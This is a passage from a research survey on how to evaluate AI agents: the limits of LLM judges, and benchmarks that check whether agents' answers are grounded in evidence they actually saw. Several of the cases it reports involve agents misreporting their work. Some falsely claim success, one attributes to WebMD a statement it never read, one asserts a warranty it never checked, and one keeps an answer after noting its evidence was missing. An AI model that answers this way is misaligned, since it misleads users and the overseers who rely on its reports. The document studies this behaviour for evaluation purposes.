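Five judges tried to tell these runs from real successes, using several prompts and in some cases the full task specification. None had an AUROC above 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

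A simple program that learned from word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It had an advantage because it trained on runs with known outcomes and because Advani had used phrases in the closing messages to identify false successes. But hiding the most important of those phrases barely changed its accuracy.

Sometimes the judge detects a problem but the surrounding software doesn't act on it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's agent, which takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

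In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. A better model would not have fixed this, because it would have had the same three categories and the gate didn't use the scores. The gate blocked only crashes and a few predefined errors.

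### When judges do well

Judges do better when they have specific questions and direct evidence. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote a script that handles customer requests correctly, then inserted one error at a time, such as a refund without an eligibility check. When the error left the final reply unchanged, a small model that saw only the request and that reply flagged 34% to 76% of errors, depending on the category. It flagged the matching error-free runs just as often, so its flags did not help identify which runs contained these errors.

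Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting the difference between the flag rate on faulty runs and the flag rate on their error-free originals. Here that difference was zero. When told to check every step, the same model flagged all 200 errors that left the reply unchanged and none of 100 error-free runs. It still missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi added to replies.

The runs were short and followed a fixed procedure, so they were probably easier to judge than real conversations. Even with zero false alarms in 100 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs contained an error, just over half of the judge's flags might be correct.

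A similar division of the work helps with long traces. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 locate errors in research traces. When it read each trace whole, 29% of the steps it flagged matched the human labels, compared with 82% when their system had it assess the steps separately. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which developed the system. They also found that human annotators sometimes blamed the model and sometimes the tool for the same kind of faulty tool call.

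Judging whether an agent completed a task on a phone or website can be easier than judging policy compliance, because screenshots often show the result. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best judge matched human labels on 90.9% of 931 phone runs. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4%. A judge that always answered "success" would have scored 53%.

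Microsoft's Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks, also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. It writes its criteria before seeing the run, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that it passed only 1% to 8% of the runs that people had failed, but failed nearly a third of the runs that people had passed. It therefore suits a team that worries more about false passes than about rejecting good work.

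A judge can also check the application itself. On phone tasks, *VeriCUA* (2026) reduced false passes from 15.4% to 7.7% this way, but it reached no verdict on 18% of the runs.

Judges can miss violations even when they have the written rules. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave judges the guidelines for simulated customer-service conversations with planted violations. GPT-5 caught 78% to 84% of the violating turns, depending on the industry, but it judged every turn correctly in only 28% to 47% of conversations. The researchers favored violations that another judge had missed, so the test is harder than ordinary traffic.

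### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A team that knows how often its judge errs can estimate the true pass rate. If the judge passes a share *s* of good runs, a share *f* of bad runs and a share *q* of all runs, then

true pass rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The correction works only if the judge can distinguish good runs from bad ones. Im's figures imply that the original judge passed about 97% of the runs the agent handled correctly and 92% of the others. Because this gap is so small, an error of one percentage point in *q* changes the estimate by about 22 points.

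Even a better judge's error rates can change from one agent to another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) corrected each web agent's score using error rates from the other agents, and the corrected scores were off by between −18.6 and +9.7 points. A company that changes the model behind its agent should therefore label a fresh sample of runs before relying on the judge's new pass rate.

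## EVIDENT: web agents that answer without looking

Many web agent tasks end in an answer and don't change any record that a judge could inspect. A judge that reads only the answer can't tell whether the agent looked anything up. In one test, the user asked what WebMD, a health-information site, says about burnout. The agent replied that, according to WebMD, burnout is a genuine medical condition linked to stress and exhaustion, and that the site has advice on coping with it. But the agent had only reached a page of search results with headings such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout." The statement it attributed to WebMD never appeared on its screen, so the model probably generated it from its training.

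The user asked for WebMD's position, and the agent never saw it, although the statement is plausible and may be true. The example comes from EVIDENT, a benchmark that Nam and colleagues published in November 2026. It contains 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. Each task comes with a list of the facts an agent must see to justify its answer.

### Listing facts without prescribing a route

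In one task, the user has a tiny apartment and a cousin who sometimes sleeps over, and wants a suitable piece of furniture from IKEA. The evidence list has three entries, which require the agent to identify a compact kind of furniture that a guest can sleep on, see on the product page that the item works as a bed without dominating the room, and consider visible details such as price or dimensions. A sofa bed and a folding guest bed could both meet these requirements. The guidelines for writing these lists give an example of a bad entry, one that requires the agent to type "sofa bed" into the search bar. That entry would fail an agent that found the same product through a menu.

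Every entry must be visible on the website, necessary to justify the answer, and independent of any particular answer. The writer counts a fact as necessary if an agent that hadn't checked it could only have answered correctly by luck. For example, one user wants sneakers from eBay but trusts only listings with an authenticity badge. The agent must see the badge, because a famous brand or a high price doesn't prove that the listing has one.

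To find out whether such lists depend on who writes them, two annotators separately wrote lists for 50 randomly chosen tasks without seeing the originals. A third annotator judged that the two lists had the same meaning throughout, regardless of wording, for 48 tasks (96%). With only 50 tasks, the true rate could be as low as about 87%. The annotators also shared guidelines that suggest about three entries in a fixed order (interpret the request, find a candidate, verify the conditions), which makes disagreement less likely. A company that writes its own lists would probably need similar guidelines to get similar agreement.

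### Three nested rates

EVIDENT gives each run three scores, each either 0 or 1:

- *s* is 1 if the answer completes the task.
- *e* is 1 if the agent saw everything on the evidence list.
- *g* is 1 if what the agent saw supports every core claim in the answer.

Averaging over all tasks gives three rates:

task success rate = average of *s*

evidence success rate = average of *s* × *e*

grounded success rate = average of *s* × *e* × *g*

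Each rate can't be higher than the one before it. The drop from the first to the second is the share of tasks where the answer looks successful but evidence is missing. The drop from the second to the third is the share where the agent saw the evidence but claimed more than it supports.

The WebMD answer has *s* = 1 and *e* = 0, so it counts only toward task success. Suppose the agent had opened WebMD's article on burnout and reported its definition correctly, but added a recovery time that the article doesn't mention. Then *e* would be 1 and *g* would be 0, and the run would count toward the first two rates.

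EVIDENT has no answer key because several answers can be acceptable. An LLM judge decides whether an answer completes the task, so task success is a looser measure than answer accuracy.

### How the agents scored

Nam and colleagues tested three commercial models in May 2026: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced them.

| Agent | Language | Task success | Evidence also seen | Claims also supported |
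|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | English | 87.14% | 70.00% | 55.71% |
| Claude | English | 80.00% | 57.14% | 35.71% |
| GPT | English | 70.00% | 61.43% | 51.43% |
| Gemini | Korean | 81.33% | 70.67% | 45.33% |
| Claude | Korean | 74.00% | 42.00% | 30.00% |
| GPT | Korean | 56.67% | 44.00% | 27.33% |

On the English tasks, Claude was ten points ahead of GPT in task success but 16 points behind when the evidence also had to support the claims. MolmoWeb-8B, a small open model, also beat Claude on that second measure, with 45.71%, although it completed only 57.14% of the tasks. Gemini's lead over GPT in the last column is three tasks out of 70, too few to rank them. The Korean tasks use different websites, so the table doesn't show how well the models handle each language.

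Converting the percentages back into tasks and combining the languages shows how the agents' unsupported answers differ.

| Agent | Successful answers (of 220) | Fully supported | Claims go beyond the evidence | Required evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 183 | 107 | 48 | 28 |
| Claude | 167 | 70 | 33 | 64 |
| GPT | 134 | 77 | 32 | 25 |

Gemini's more common error was to overstate evidence it had seen, while Claude's was to answer without seeing the evidence. Fixing the first requires more careful writing and fixing the second requires gathering more evidence before answering, so an engineer who knew only the grounded success rate wouldn't know which to work on.

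Agents had more trouble when they had to infer what the user needed. On English tasks that mainly required the agent to match everyday words to a website's labels, Gemini completed 26 of 27 and supported its answer in 22. On tasks with unstated requirements, such as the IKEA request, it completed 17 of 21 but supported its answer in only nine.

Supported answers did not generally require longer runs. On the Korean tasks, Gemini's successful runs took 18.9 steps on average, and those with fully supported answers took 15.9. GPT's averages were 27.5 and 23.7. Claude was an exception, with 12.8 steps for successful runs and 17.4 for supported ones. The published averages put Claude's successful runs with missing evidence at only about six steps, and Gemini's at about 28, though the Gemini figure is based on just 16 runs. Claude seems to have answered before looking properly, while Gemini often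 looked for a long time without finding the evidence and answered anyway. Requiring a minimum number of steps might help with Claude's problem but not Gemini's.

The researchers also tried telling Gemini not to rely on its internal knowledge. On the Korean tasks, supported answers fell from 68 to 62, and they conclude that such instructions are not enough to improve grounding. But successful answers without full support fell by half, from 54 to 27. A company that prefers no answer to an unverified one might accept that trade if the agent admits it found nothing. The three rates don't show whether it does, because an admission and a wrong answer both count as failures.

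### Turning screenshots into text

A run can last 50 steps and produce dozens of screenshots. If a judge takes them all at once, it has to shrink them and may lose small print and badges. If it takes them in batches, it can lose track of earlier pages. EVIDENT's judge, the open model Qwen3-VL-235B, therefore works in three steps:

1. It writes down what each screenshot shows, including text, prices, icons and the contents of photos, without assessing the agent.
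2. It splits the agent's answer into claims, then matches each claim and each entry on the evidence list to items from step 1.
3. It decides whether those items explicitly support the claims and satisfy the list. It may not use its own knowledge of the subject.

The researchers compared the judge with human annotators on 126 runs. Each run received one of four labels: task failure, missing evidence, claims beyond the evidence, or full support. The judge matched the human label on 115 runs (91.27%), with a kappa of 0.864. Much of this agreement is due to the extraction step. Agreement was 89% to 97%, depending on run length, when the judge used extracted text, but only 58% to 72% when the same model judged the screenshots directly.

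Three people also reviewed 27 Gemini runs that the judge had flagged for missing evidence, and all three agreed with the flag on 25. They reviewed only flagged runs, so the review doesn't show how many cases the judge missed.

Later steps can't recover anything the first step omits. One agent recommended a piece of furniture for its round top and slim legs, which a product photo clearly showed. The extracted text left out those details, and all three judge models the researchers tried failed to recognize the answer as supported. The incomplete record made a careful agent look careless, as the lost log entry did in the cancellation example.

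### Are the lists too strict?

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that EVIDENT may give too little credit for combining observation with common sense, as people often do. But they argue that the tasks concern things like prices, availability and a product's appearance, which a model can't verify from memory.

One of the paper's examples shows both sides of the argument. A user with five years in finance and no technical background wanted a beginner-friendly data analytics certificate from Coursera, an online course site. The agent waited on the home page for two steps, opened nothing, and recommended the Google Data Analytics certificate. It described the curriculum in detail and explained why the course would suit someone from finance.

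The list for this task has four entries. A card on the home page confirmed two of them: the course's title and provider, and that it awards a certificate. The third requires a description or curriculum stating that the course covers data analytics. The judge at first accepted the title as proof, but the researchers overruled it. Their decision seems pedantic, since few people would doubt that a course called "Google Data Analytics" covers data analytics. But the user's decision depends on the fourth entry, that the course suits beginners, and the agent had seen nothing about it.

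The objection is stronger against the third rate, supported claims (55.71% for Gemini), than against the second, seeing the evidence (70.00%). Under the judge's instructions, a reason for a recommendation counts as supported only if the website states it explicitly, and a claim fails if its support needs a word like "likely" or "suggests." A good shop assistant would often fail that test. The judge's 91% agreement with human annotators doesn't answer the objection, because the annotators applied the same strict criteria.

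Nam and colleagues suggest marking some entries as optional in future versions. A company could do this from the start, making beginner suitability mandatory and the curriculum optional, just as it might separate mandatory rules from preferred steps.

### Giving credit for part of the list

The Coursera agent saw two of the four required facts. EVIDENT scores this as 0, the same as seeing none, while a graded measure of coverage would give it 50%. If every task requires four facts and an agent always sees three, its average coverage is 75%, but it never has enough evidence. An agent that sees all four facts in three-quarters of its runs and none in the rest has the same average, but it has complete evidence 75% of the time. Reporting both the average and the share of runs with 100% coverage distinguishes these two agents.

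Chung and colleagues calculate the graded measure described at the start when an agent first commits to a final action. The measure can be exact because they built the websites, so their software can identify which details each screen displays. The software also adds decoys that match the right item on the results page and differ from it only on the individual item pages, so an agent usually has to open several items to tell them apart.

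One task asks for a women's dress with a two-year warranty. UI-TARS, a small web agent, opened a dress's page and put the dress in the cart without scrolling down to the warranty, yet it wrote in its reasoning that the dress had a two-year warranty. In another task, the same agent had to find a camping product weighing 0.3 pounds. It found one on the first page it opened, checked the other two results anyway, and then put the right one in the cart with 100% coverage.

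Full inspection isn't always necessary. UI-TARS was asked to star the email that mentions a particular code name. It searched for the name and starred the result, in three actions. The reference solution opened three similar emails and took seven actions.

Among the six agents that Chung and colleagues tested, those with higher coverage tended to have higher success rates, with a correlation of about 0.98. The three small agents mentioned earlier were lowest on both measures. Qwen3.5-122B had 89.1% coverage and 58.2% success. The agents based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had coverage above 96%, and their success rates were 82.7% and 85.3%, respectively.

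The pattern may not hold within a single agent. GUI-Owl, another of the small agents, saw 96.2% of the listed information on the housing website but completed only 20.0% of the tasks there. On the code-hosting site, it saw 55.8% and completed 43.3%. Across all ten sites, the correlation between its coverage and success is only about 0.07. The sites differ in difficulty and in what their lists require, so coverage on one isn't directly comparable with coverage on another.

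### Coverage in search agents

A search agent answers a difficult question by running many searches over a large collection of documents. Its coverage is the share of the required evidence that those searches retrieve. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) divide each question into smaller ones and record which passages answer them.

One question asks for the dynasty of the father of the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. The agent needs to learn that the king was Naratheinkha, that his father was Narathu, and that Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty. In one run, a search retrieved the first and third facts but not the second, so coverage was 2/3. A stricter version counts a fact only when the agent also has the facts it depends on. By that measure coverage was 1/3, because the third fact doesn't count unless the agent knows that Narathu was the king's father.

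Huang and colleagues trained two versions of a small Qwen model. They rewarded one only for its answers and the other also for searches that found new evidence. On 1,200 questions, the second version covered more of the evidence on average (31.97% against 27.51%) and found all of it for more questions (167 against 142). Both versions gave better answers on questions where their coverage was higher.

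*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) is a benchmark of 830 harder questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which people have marked the relevant ones. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on it with the same search software. The share of relevant documents found within 25 searches correlated with accuracy at 0.99. More searching did not mean better answers. The least accurate agent, gpt-oss-120b, typically made 33 searches per question and answered 38.0% correctly, while the most accurate, GLM 5.1, made 14 and answered 74.1%.

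Coverage also helps explain wrong answers. Kimi K2.6 and Deepseek V4 Pro were almost equally accurate, at 69.2% and 68.6%, but they failed differently. Kimi had found a document containing the answer in 52% of its failures, so it would gain more from better use of its search results. Deepseek had found no such document in most of its failures and would gain more from better searches.

An agent can have the evidence it needs even when its coverage is low. On a version of the benchmark with a different document collection, *CORE* (2026) found that accuracy was well above the share of relevant documents retrieved, because many documents state the same facts. Measuring coverage against a list of facts avoids this problem, since any document that states a fact can satisfy its entry.

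### Why the correlation doesn't show cause

The correlation of 0.99 comes from only six agents. A more capable model may both search better and reason better about the results, so coverage and accuracy would rise together even if the extra documents made no difference. Easy questions can have the same effect, because their evidence is easier to find and their answers are easier to work out. Huang and colleagues therefore caution that their comparison of answers at different levels of coverage doesn't isolate how well the model uses evidence, since the groups contain different questions.

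Liu and colleagues controlled for question difficulty by comparing agents on the same question. On 366 questions, some agents found a document containing the answer and others didn't. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. This is strong evidence that agents rarely succeed on these questions without such a document. It doesn't show that giving a weaker agent more documents would raise its accuracy to 73.8%, because the agents that found one may have been better, or may have already suspected the answer and searched for confirmation.

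Experiments that change what an agent receives are more informative. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, replacing a keyword search engine with a stronger one raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.12%. The stronger engine probably caused the gain, since the model was the same. But changing the engine affects the order of the results and the agent's later searches, as well as the number of relevant documents found.

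In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) increased the number of results per search from five to 20 without changing the search engine. The conversations included an earlier wrong answer that the agent had to overcome. The share of answer-bearing documents in the results rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0). Between the weakest and strongest of Liu and colleagues' agents, accuracy rose by about 1.35 points for each one-point rise in this share. At that rate, the 8.6-point rise would have added nearly 12 points of accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different agents and search software, but it suggests that much of the correlation between this share and accuracy comes from differences between the agents.

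The extra documents may have had little effect because the agents saw only a title and a short preview of each result unless they opened the page, and they opened pages containing the answer no more often than before. In a smaller experiment with about 25 questions, Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, but the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. When the researchers put the decisive passage directly into the model's input instead of an unhelpful one, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron, another open model. Nemotron gained less partly because in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached the limit and then gave no answer.

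Anyone reporting a coverage figure for a search agent therefore needs to define what counts as seen: a document in the search results, a page the agent opened, or a passage included in the model's input. Even when a passage was in the input, the model may not have based its answer on it.

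## Data and research agents: right answers for the wrong reasons

Checking answers against a key can't reveal that an agent ignored its evidence, or processed it wrongly, if the answer is right anyway. It does expose wrong answers that come from misread evidence, which are common. *Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models expert-written statements of the evidence for questions about scientific figures, and the best model still answered only 69.1% of the hardest questions correctly.

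A tester can look for right answers reached for the wrong reasons by checking the computation behind an answer, checking which items the agent inspected before answering, or changing the evidence to see whether the answer changes.

### Checking the computation

A data agent usually translates a question into SQL, the standard database query language, then runs the query and reports the result. Suppose a manager asks for total March revenue, excluding trial accounts, and the database contains four customers.

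| Customer | Account | March revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Ames | Paid | $400 |
| Boyd | Paid | $300 |
| Cruz | Paid | $500 |
| Diaz | Trial | $0 |

The correct query keeps only the paid accounts and adds up their revenue, which gives $1,200. An agent that forgets the filter adds up all four rows and also gets $1,200, because the trial customer paid nothing. If the manager then asks for the average per paying customer, the same mistake gives $300 instead of $400. If Diaz buys a $100 add-on in April while still on the trial, the total will be wrong too.

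Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, call this case "correct answer / invalid trace" (CAIT) and measure how common it is:

CAIT rate = (correct answers whose query fails the check) / (all correct answers)

An "invalid trace" here is a recorded query that does the wrong thing, which is a different problem from an incomplete record.

The experiment used 100 questions from BIRD, a benchmark of plain-language questions about databases, each with a reference query. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, wrote a query for each question under three different prompts. A program ran the model's query and the reference query and compared the results to decide whether the answer was correct. It then compared the operations in the two queries, such as joins between tables, filters, grouping and sorting. The model's query failed this second check if an important operation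 was missing or different.

| Prompt | Queries that passed the check | Correct answers | Correct answers that failed the check | CAIT rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the query directly | 39 | 20 | 11 | 55.0% (31.5–76.9%) |
| Summarize the operations first | 43 | 22 | 13 | 59.1% (36.4–79.3%) |
| Write a structured plan first | 40 | 24 | 11 | 45.8% (25.6–67.2%) |

About half of the correct answers came from queries that failed the check. The intervals are wide because so few answers were correct, and they overlap too much to show that any prompt is better.

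The check is also rough. It fails some queries that are equivalent to the reference but written differently, so Dutta and Moharir warn that the CAIT rate combines wrong queries with queries the program couldn't verify. A query can also pass because it has the right structure but still be wrong, for example by filtering on the wrong value. Across the three prompts, only 31 of the 122 queries that passed returned the right answer. The study shows that an answer and its computation can differ in correctness, but its rates are a poor estimate of how often a right answer comes from a wrong computation.

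Running both queries on different data is a stronger test. In the revenue example, adding a trial customer who has paid something would expose the missing filter. *SynSQL* (2026) generates extra databases for this purpose. Requiring correct results on these as well as on the original lowered accuracy on BIRD by 6% to 9%. This suggests that answers that are right by coincidence make up much less than half of the total, at least for the specialized systems *SynSQL* tested.

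*SpotIt* (2025) uses formal methods to search for a database on which two queries return different results. Sometimes the reference query is wrong. One reference query in BIRD contains a condition that the database always treats as false, yet it returns the same date as the model's query on the benchmark's own data. Asking a language model to imagine a database on which the results differ is less reliable. In *The Stochastic Shift* (2026), this approach rejected about 32% of correct queries.

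### Checking the path

When a figure on a company's dashboard looks wrong, an agent needs more than one query to trace the problem back through the tables behind it. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tests this by planting faults in data pipelines, the chains of steps that turn raw records into reports, and showing the agent only the symptom. Software plants each fault, so the defective object and the tables that connect it to the symptom are known in advance, and nobody has to list the evidence by hand.

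If *P* is the set of items on the accepted path and *V* is the set of items the agent inspected, then

evidence recall = (number of items in both *V* and *P*) / (number of items in *P*)

evidence precision = (number of items in both *V* and *P*) / (number of items in *V*)

DataTrace calls an answer a lucky guess if it names the right object but recall, another term for evidence coverage, is below 0.5.

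In the paper's main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when it should show $127 million, and nothing has raised an error. The table of exchange rates is supplying the previous day's rates. These feed into the payments table, then the revenue table, then the dashboard. The accepted path contains the three tables. Suppose that two agents both correctly blame the exchange rates after these investigations:

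| Items inspected | Recall | Precision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard, revenue, payments, exchange rates | 3/3 | 3/4 | Grounded |
| Dashboard, build log, revenue | 1/3 | 1/3 | Lucky guess |

An agent that opened every table in the database would have perfect recall but low precision. Low precision isn't always a fault, because a careful investigator also opens tables to rule them out.

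Seven commercial models attempted 64 tasks twice each. They found the right cause in 48% of the 896 runs, and on average 18% of a model's correct answers were lucky guesses. That share was between 15% and 23% for each model and showed no clear relationship with accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, was right in 68.8% of runs and both right and grounded in 58.6%.

All 75 lucky guesses came from tasks in which something had visibly failed, such as a build that stopped with an error. They made up 23% of the 326 correct answers on those tasks. On tasks like the exchange-rate example, where a number was wrong but no error appeared, all 105 correct answers were grounded. This seems to be because error messages reveal the answer. When someone renames a column, the build error includes the missing column's name. In a pilot, GPT-5 found the cause of every such fault, and 92% of its runs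 counted as lucky guesses.

In another experiment, the researchers withheld the logs and replaced the specific symptom with a generic description. GPT-5 mini's lucky guesses fell from 15% of runs to none, but its accuracy also fell from 35% to 10%. This supports the explanation, but it also suggests that "lucky guess" is the wrong name for many of these answers. An engineer who reads "column not found" and names the column has used evidence, though not the evidence on the accepted path. The label fits better when the message is consistent with several causes and the agent picks one without looking further.

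The rate also depends heavily on the threshold. In a larger collection of 20,026 runs, with different models and tasks, the share of correct answers counted as lucky guesses was 0.5% at a threshold of 0.2, 31% at 0.3, 41% at 0.5 and 70% at 0.6. The ranking of fault types by how often agents guessed was much more stable, so these results are better for identifying where agents take shortcuts than for estimating how often they do.

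DataTrace accepts only one path per task. Kwok and colleagues found that in seven of the 64 tasks, an agent could follow a shortest route from symptom to cause and still have recall below 0.5. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tests the diagnosis of cloud-computing faults, reduces this problem by accepting alternative sets of evidence. Even so, GPT-5 reached the right diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases on one test system and 29.4% on the other.

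High recall can mislead too, because an agent may open a table and then base its answer on something else. Kwok and colleagues tested this in a small pilot. Whenever an agent opened an item on the accepted path, the software replaced its contents with an access-restricted notice. Of 17 answers that had been correct and grounded, only two changed. The agents may have found the same facts elsewhere, and without repeated runs on unaltered data, even the two changes could be due to chance. But the pilot gives little support to the assumption that an agent's answer depends on what it inspected.

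### Changing the evidence

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) applies this idea to research agents more systematically, using 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a biology benchmark whose datasets record how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells. One question asks which gene identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 (the correct answer) and PAX7.

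The agent received the same question with four versions of the data:

- The original data show that PECAM1 is much more active in endothelial cells than in other cells.
- In the neutral version, the cells and genes are in a different order and the cells and donors have new identifiers, but the genes keep their names and the evidence is the same.
- In the withdrawn version, PECAM1 is missing.
- In the reversed version, the values for PECAM1 and PAX7 have changed places, so the data now point to PAX7.

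For each question, the researchers chose a statistic in advance and recalculated it on every version to confirm that the edit worked as intended. They also had to remove traces of the editing, after one agent in development detected a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file.

Their main measure gives credit only if an agent passes all three parts of the test:

evidence-grounded accuracy = share of cases in which the agent (1) answers correctly on the original data, (2) changes its answer or reports insufficient data when the evidence is withdrawn, and (3) gives the new answer when the evidence is reversed

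On the PECAM1 question, all 16 sets of runs were correct on the original data. Only three reported the missing evidence. Those three were among the five that followed the reversal to PAX7, so evidence-grounded accuracy was 3/16. After the evidence was withdrawn, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that PECAM1 was not in the dataset's gene list but chose it anyway as "the only option left," and the benchmark marked the answer correct.

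| Agent | Accuracy | Accuracy without any data | Followed the reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (using Sonnet 5) | 100% | Not tested | 67% | 39% |

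The first three agents, which ran in Anthropic's Claude Code software, averaged 95% accuracy but only 41% evidence-grounded accuracy. They could answer 83% of the questions correctly with no data. The neutral edits changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so random variation alone doesn't explain the effect of the other edits.

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly but had the lowest evidence-grounded accuracy, while Haiku, the least accurate agent, had the highest. With only six agents, this negative relationship is not statistically significant. Biomni, a biomedical agent, is an exception, with a perfect score and the second-highest evidence-grounded accuracy, although it attempted each question only once. Part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer after a withdrawal without reporting that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required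 an explicit report, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

Prior knowledge seems to explain much of why the agents failed to follow reversed data. For ten questions about genes, the researchers replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. The Claude Code agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about what guessing would give. Their accuracy with data barely changed (94% to 91%), so they could do the analysis. The share of runs that followed the reversal rose from 58% to 93%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%.

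The answer format caused part of the problem with withdrawn data. Agents had to choose one of the options, and 84% of those that reported insufficient data still chose the original answer. Adding the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" reduced the credit for original answers on withdrawn data from 77% to 31%. No agent chose the new option when it had the original data. A company can easily make the same change by giving its agent an approved way to say that it couldn't verify something.

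An ordinary LLM judge did about as badly as the benchmark's own scoring. Given the original answer key, both scored runs that ignored the reversed data above runs that followed them in almost nine out of ten comparisons. Telling the judge to fail answers that the agent's own analysis didn't support made it favor the runs that followed the data.

### When the reason matters

These tests can penalize good judgment. PECAM1 is a well-known marker of endothelial cells, and a biologist who saw a dataset pointing to PAX7 would suspect a labeling error. On another question, Sonnet 5 found that a gene associated with the eye's rod cells was most active in cone cells, concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated," and kept the textbook answer. The researchers had moved the values, so the agent was right to distrust the column. Ruling out three of four options is also a sound way to answer a question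 if one of the four must be true.

Zhang and Li reply that the measure penalizes only a failure to respond to the evidence, not knowledge itself. They also found that in most runs where the agent kept the original answer after a reversal, it never mentioned a conflict. Even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a different mix of cell types, agents followed it only 67% of the time. The best response to surprising data is probably to report the conflict and let someone check. A test for a company's agent should accept that response as well as the new answer.

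A right answer reached for the wrong reasons matters in practice mostly when the answer can change after the model is trained. A model can reliably recall what PECAM1 does, but not today's fare from Chicago to Philadelphia, whether a customer's refund has gone through, or which server failed ten minutes ago. An agent that answers such questions from memory, or assumes the usual answer, will be wrong in the unusual cases that the company built the lookup to catch.

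The evidence must also concern the right customer or item. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) tested agents on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. An agent that reads that one charge was $49.99 hasn't established the amount of another, even if the two are equal, so the evaluator links each fact to the record it came from. Claude Opus 5 judged 97.7% of proposed actions correctly when it only had to allow, block or defer them, but it succeeded in 60.3% of tasks when it had to gather the evidence and then take a single action itself. Agents sometimes looked up relevant records and then acted even though they still lacked the decisive evidence.

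A faulty query also matters more when it is reused. If a manager needs a revenue total only once, nothing is lost when a query with a missing filter happens to return the right number. But if the company saves that query and runs it every month, the missing filter will eventually make a total wrong.

During a live fault, how much the evidence behind a diagnosis matters depends on what the engineer has to do next. If the engineer can test the diagnosis in a minute by rerunning a build, a good guess is useful however the agent arrived at it. If the fix involves restarting a production database, the engineer needs to know what supports the diagnosis. *Diviner* (2026), a paper on an agent for diagnosing faults in large-scale infrastructure, points out that an agent that finds nothing leaves the engineer still investigating, while a plausible but unsupported diagnosis can send the engineer in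 the wrong direction and delay the repair.

How an agent reached its answer matters much less for stable public facts. A customer who asks what "economy class" means doesn't need the agent to look it up. It still matters when the user asks for a particular source's view, as in the WebMD example, or when the analysis is meant to test whether the accepted view is wrong, because an agent that gives the textbook answer regardless of the data can't test it.

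### Cost and live traffic

| Method | What someone has to prepare | Extra agent runs | Use on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the computation | A reference query for each question | None | Only against a plan that the agent states in advance |
| Check the path | A known cause and an accepted path | None | Only where a list of required evidence exists |
| Change the evidence | Edited data with a known correct response | At least two per question | Only by replaying stored runs |

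A real manager's question has no reference query. Dutta and Moharir suggest having the agent write an "execution contract" before it runs a query, listing the tables, filters and calculations it intends to use. Software can then block a query that lacks a filter named in the contract. This check is practical for every question, but it only catches differences between the contract and the query. If the agent misunderstood the question and left the trial-account filter out of both, the check will miss the error.

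Path checks are easy to run once the paths exist, because a program can compute recall from saved traces. In testing, the testers know the paths because they planted the faults. With real faults, somebody has to work out the cause afterward, and *Diviner* notes that some incidents never get a definitive cause. Monitoring data may also expire before anyone reviews the case. Reliable investigators may follow different routes, and a company's evidence lists for common requests will rarely cover a new kind of fault.

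Changing the evidence is the most informative method, but it also takes the most work. Zhang and Li built and checked each edit by hand, and their experiments on 22 tasks (the 18 BAISBench questions and four synthetic genetics problems) took 2,944 runs. A company also can't show its agent a false account balance while the agent is serving a real customer.

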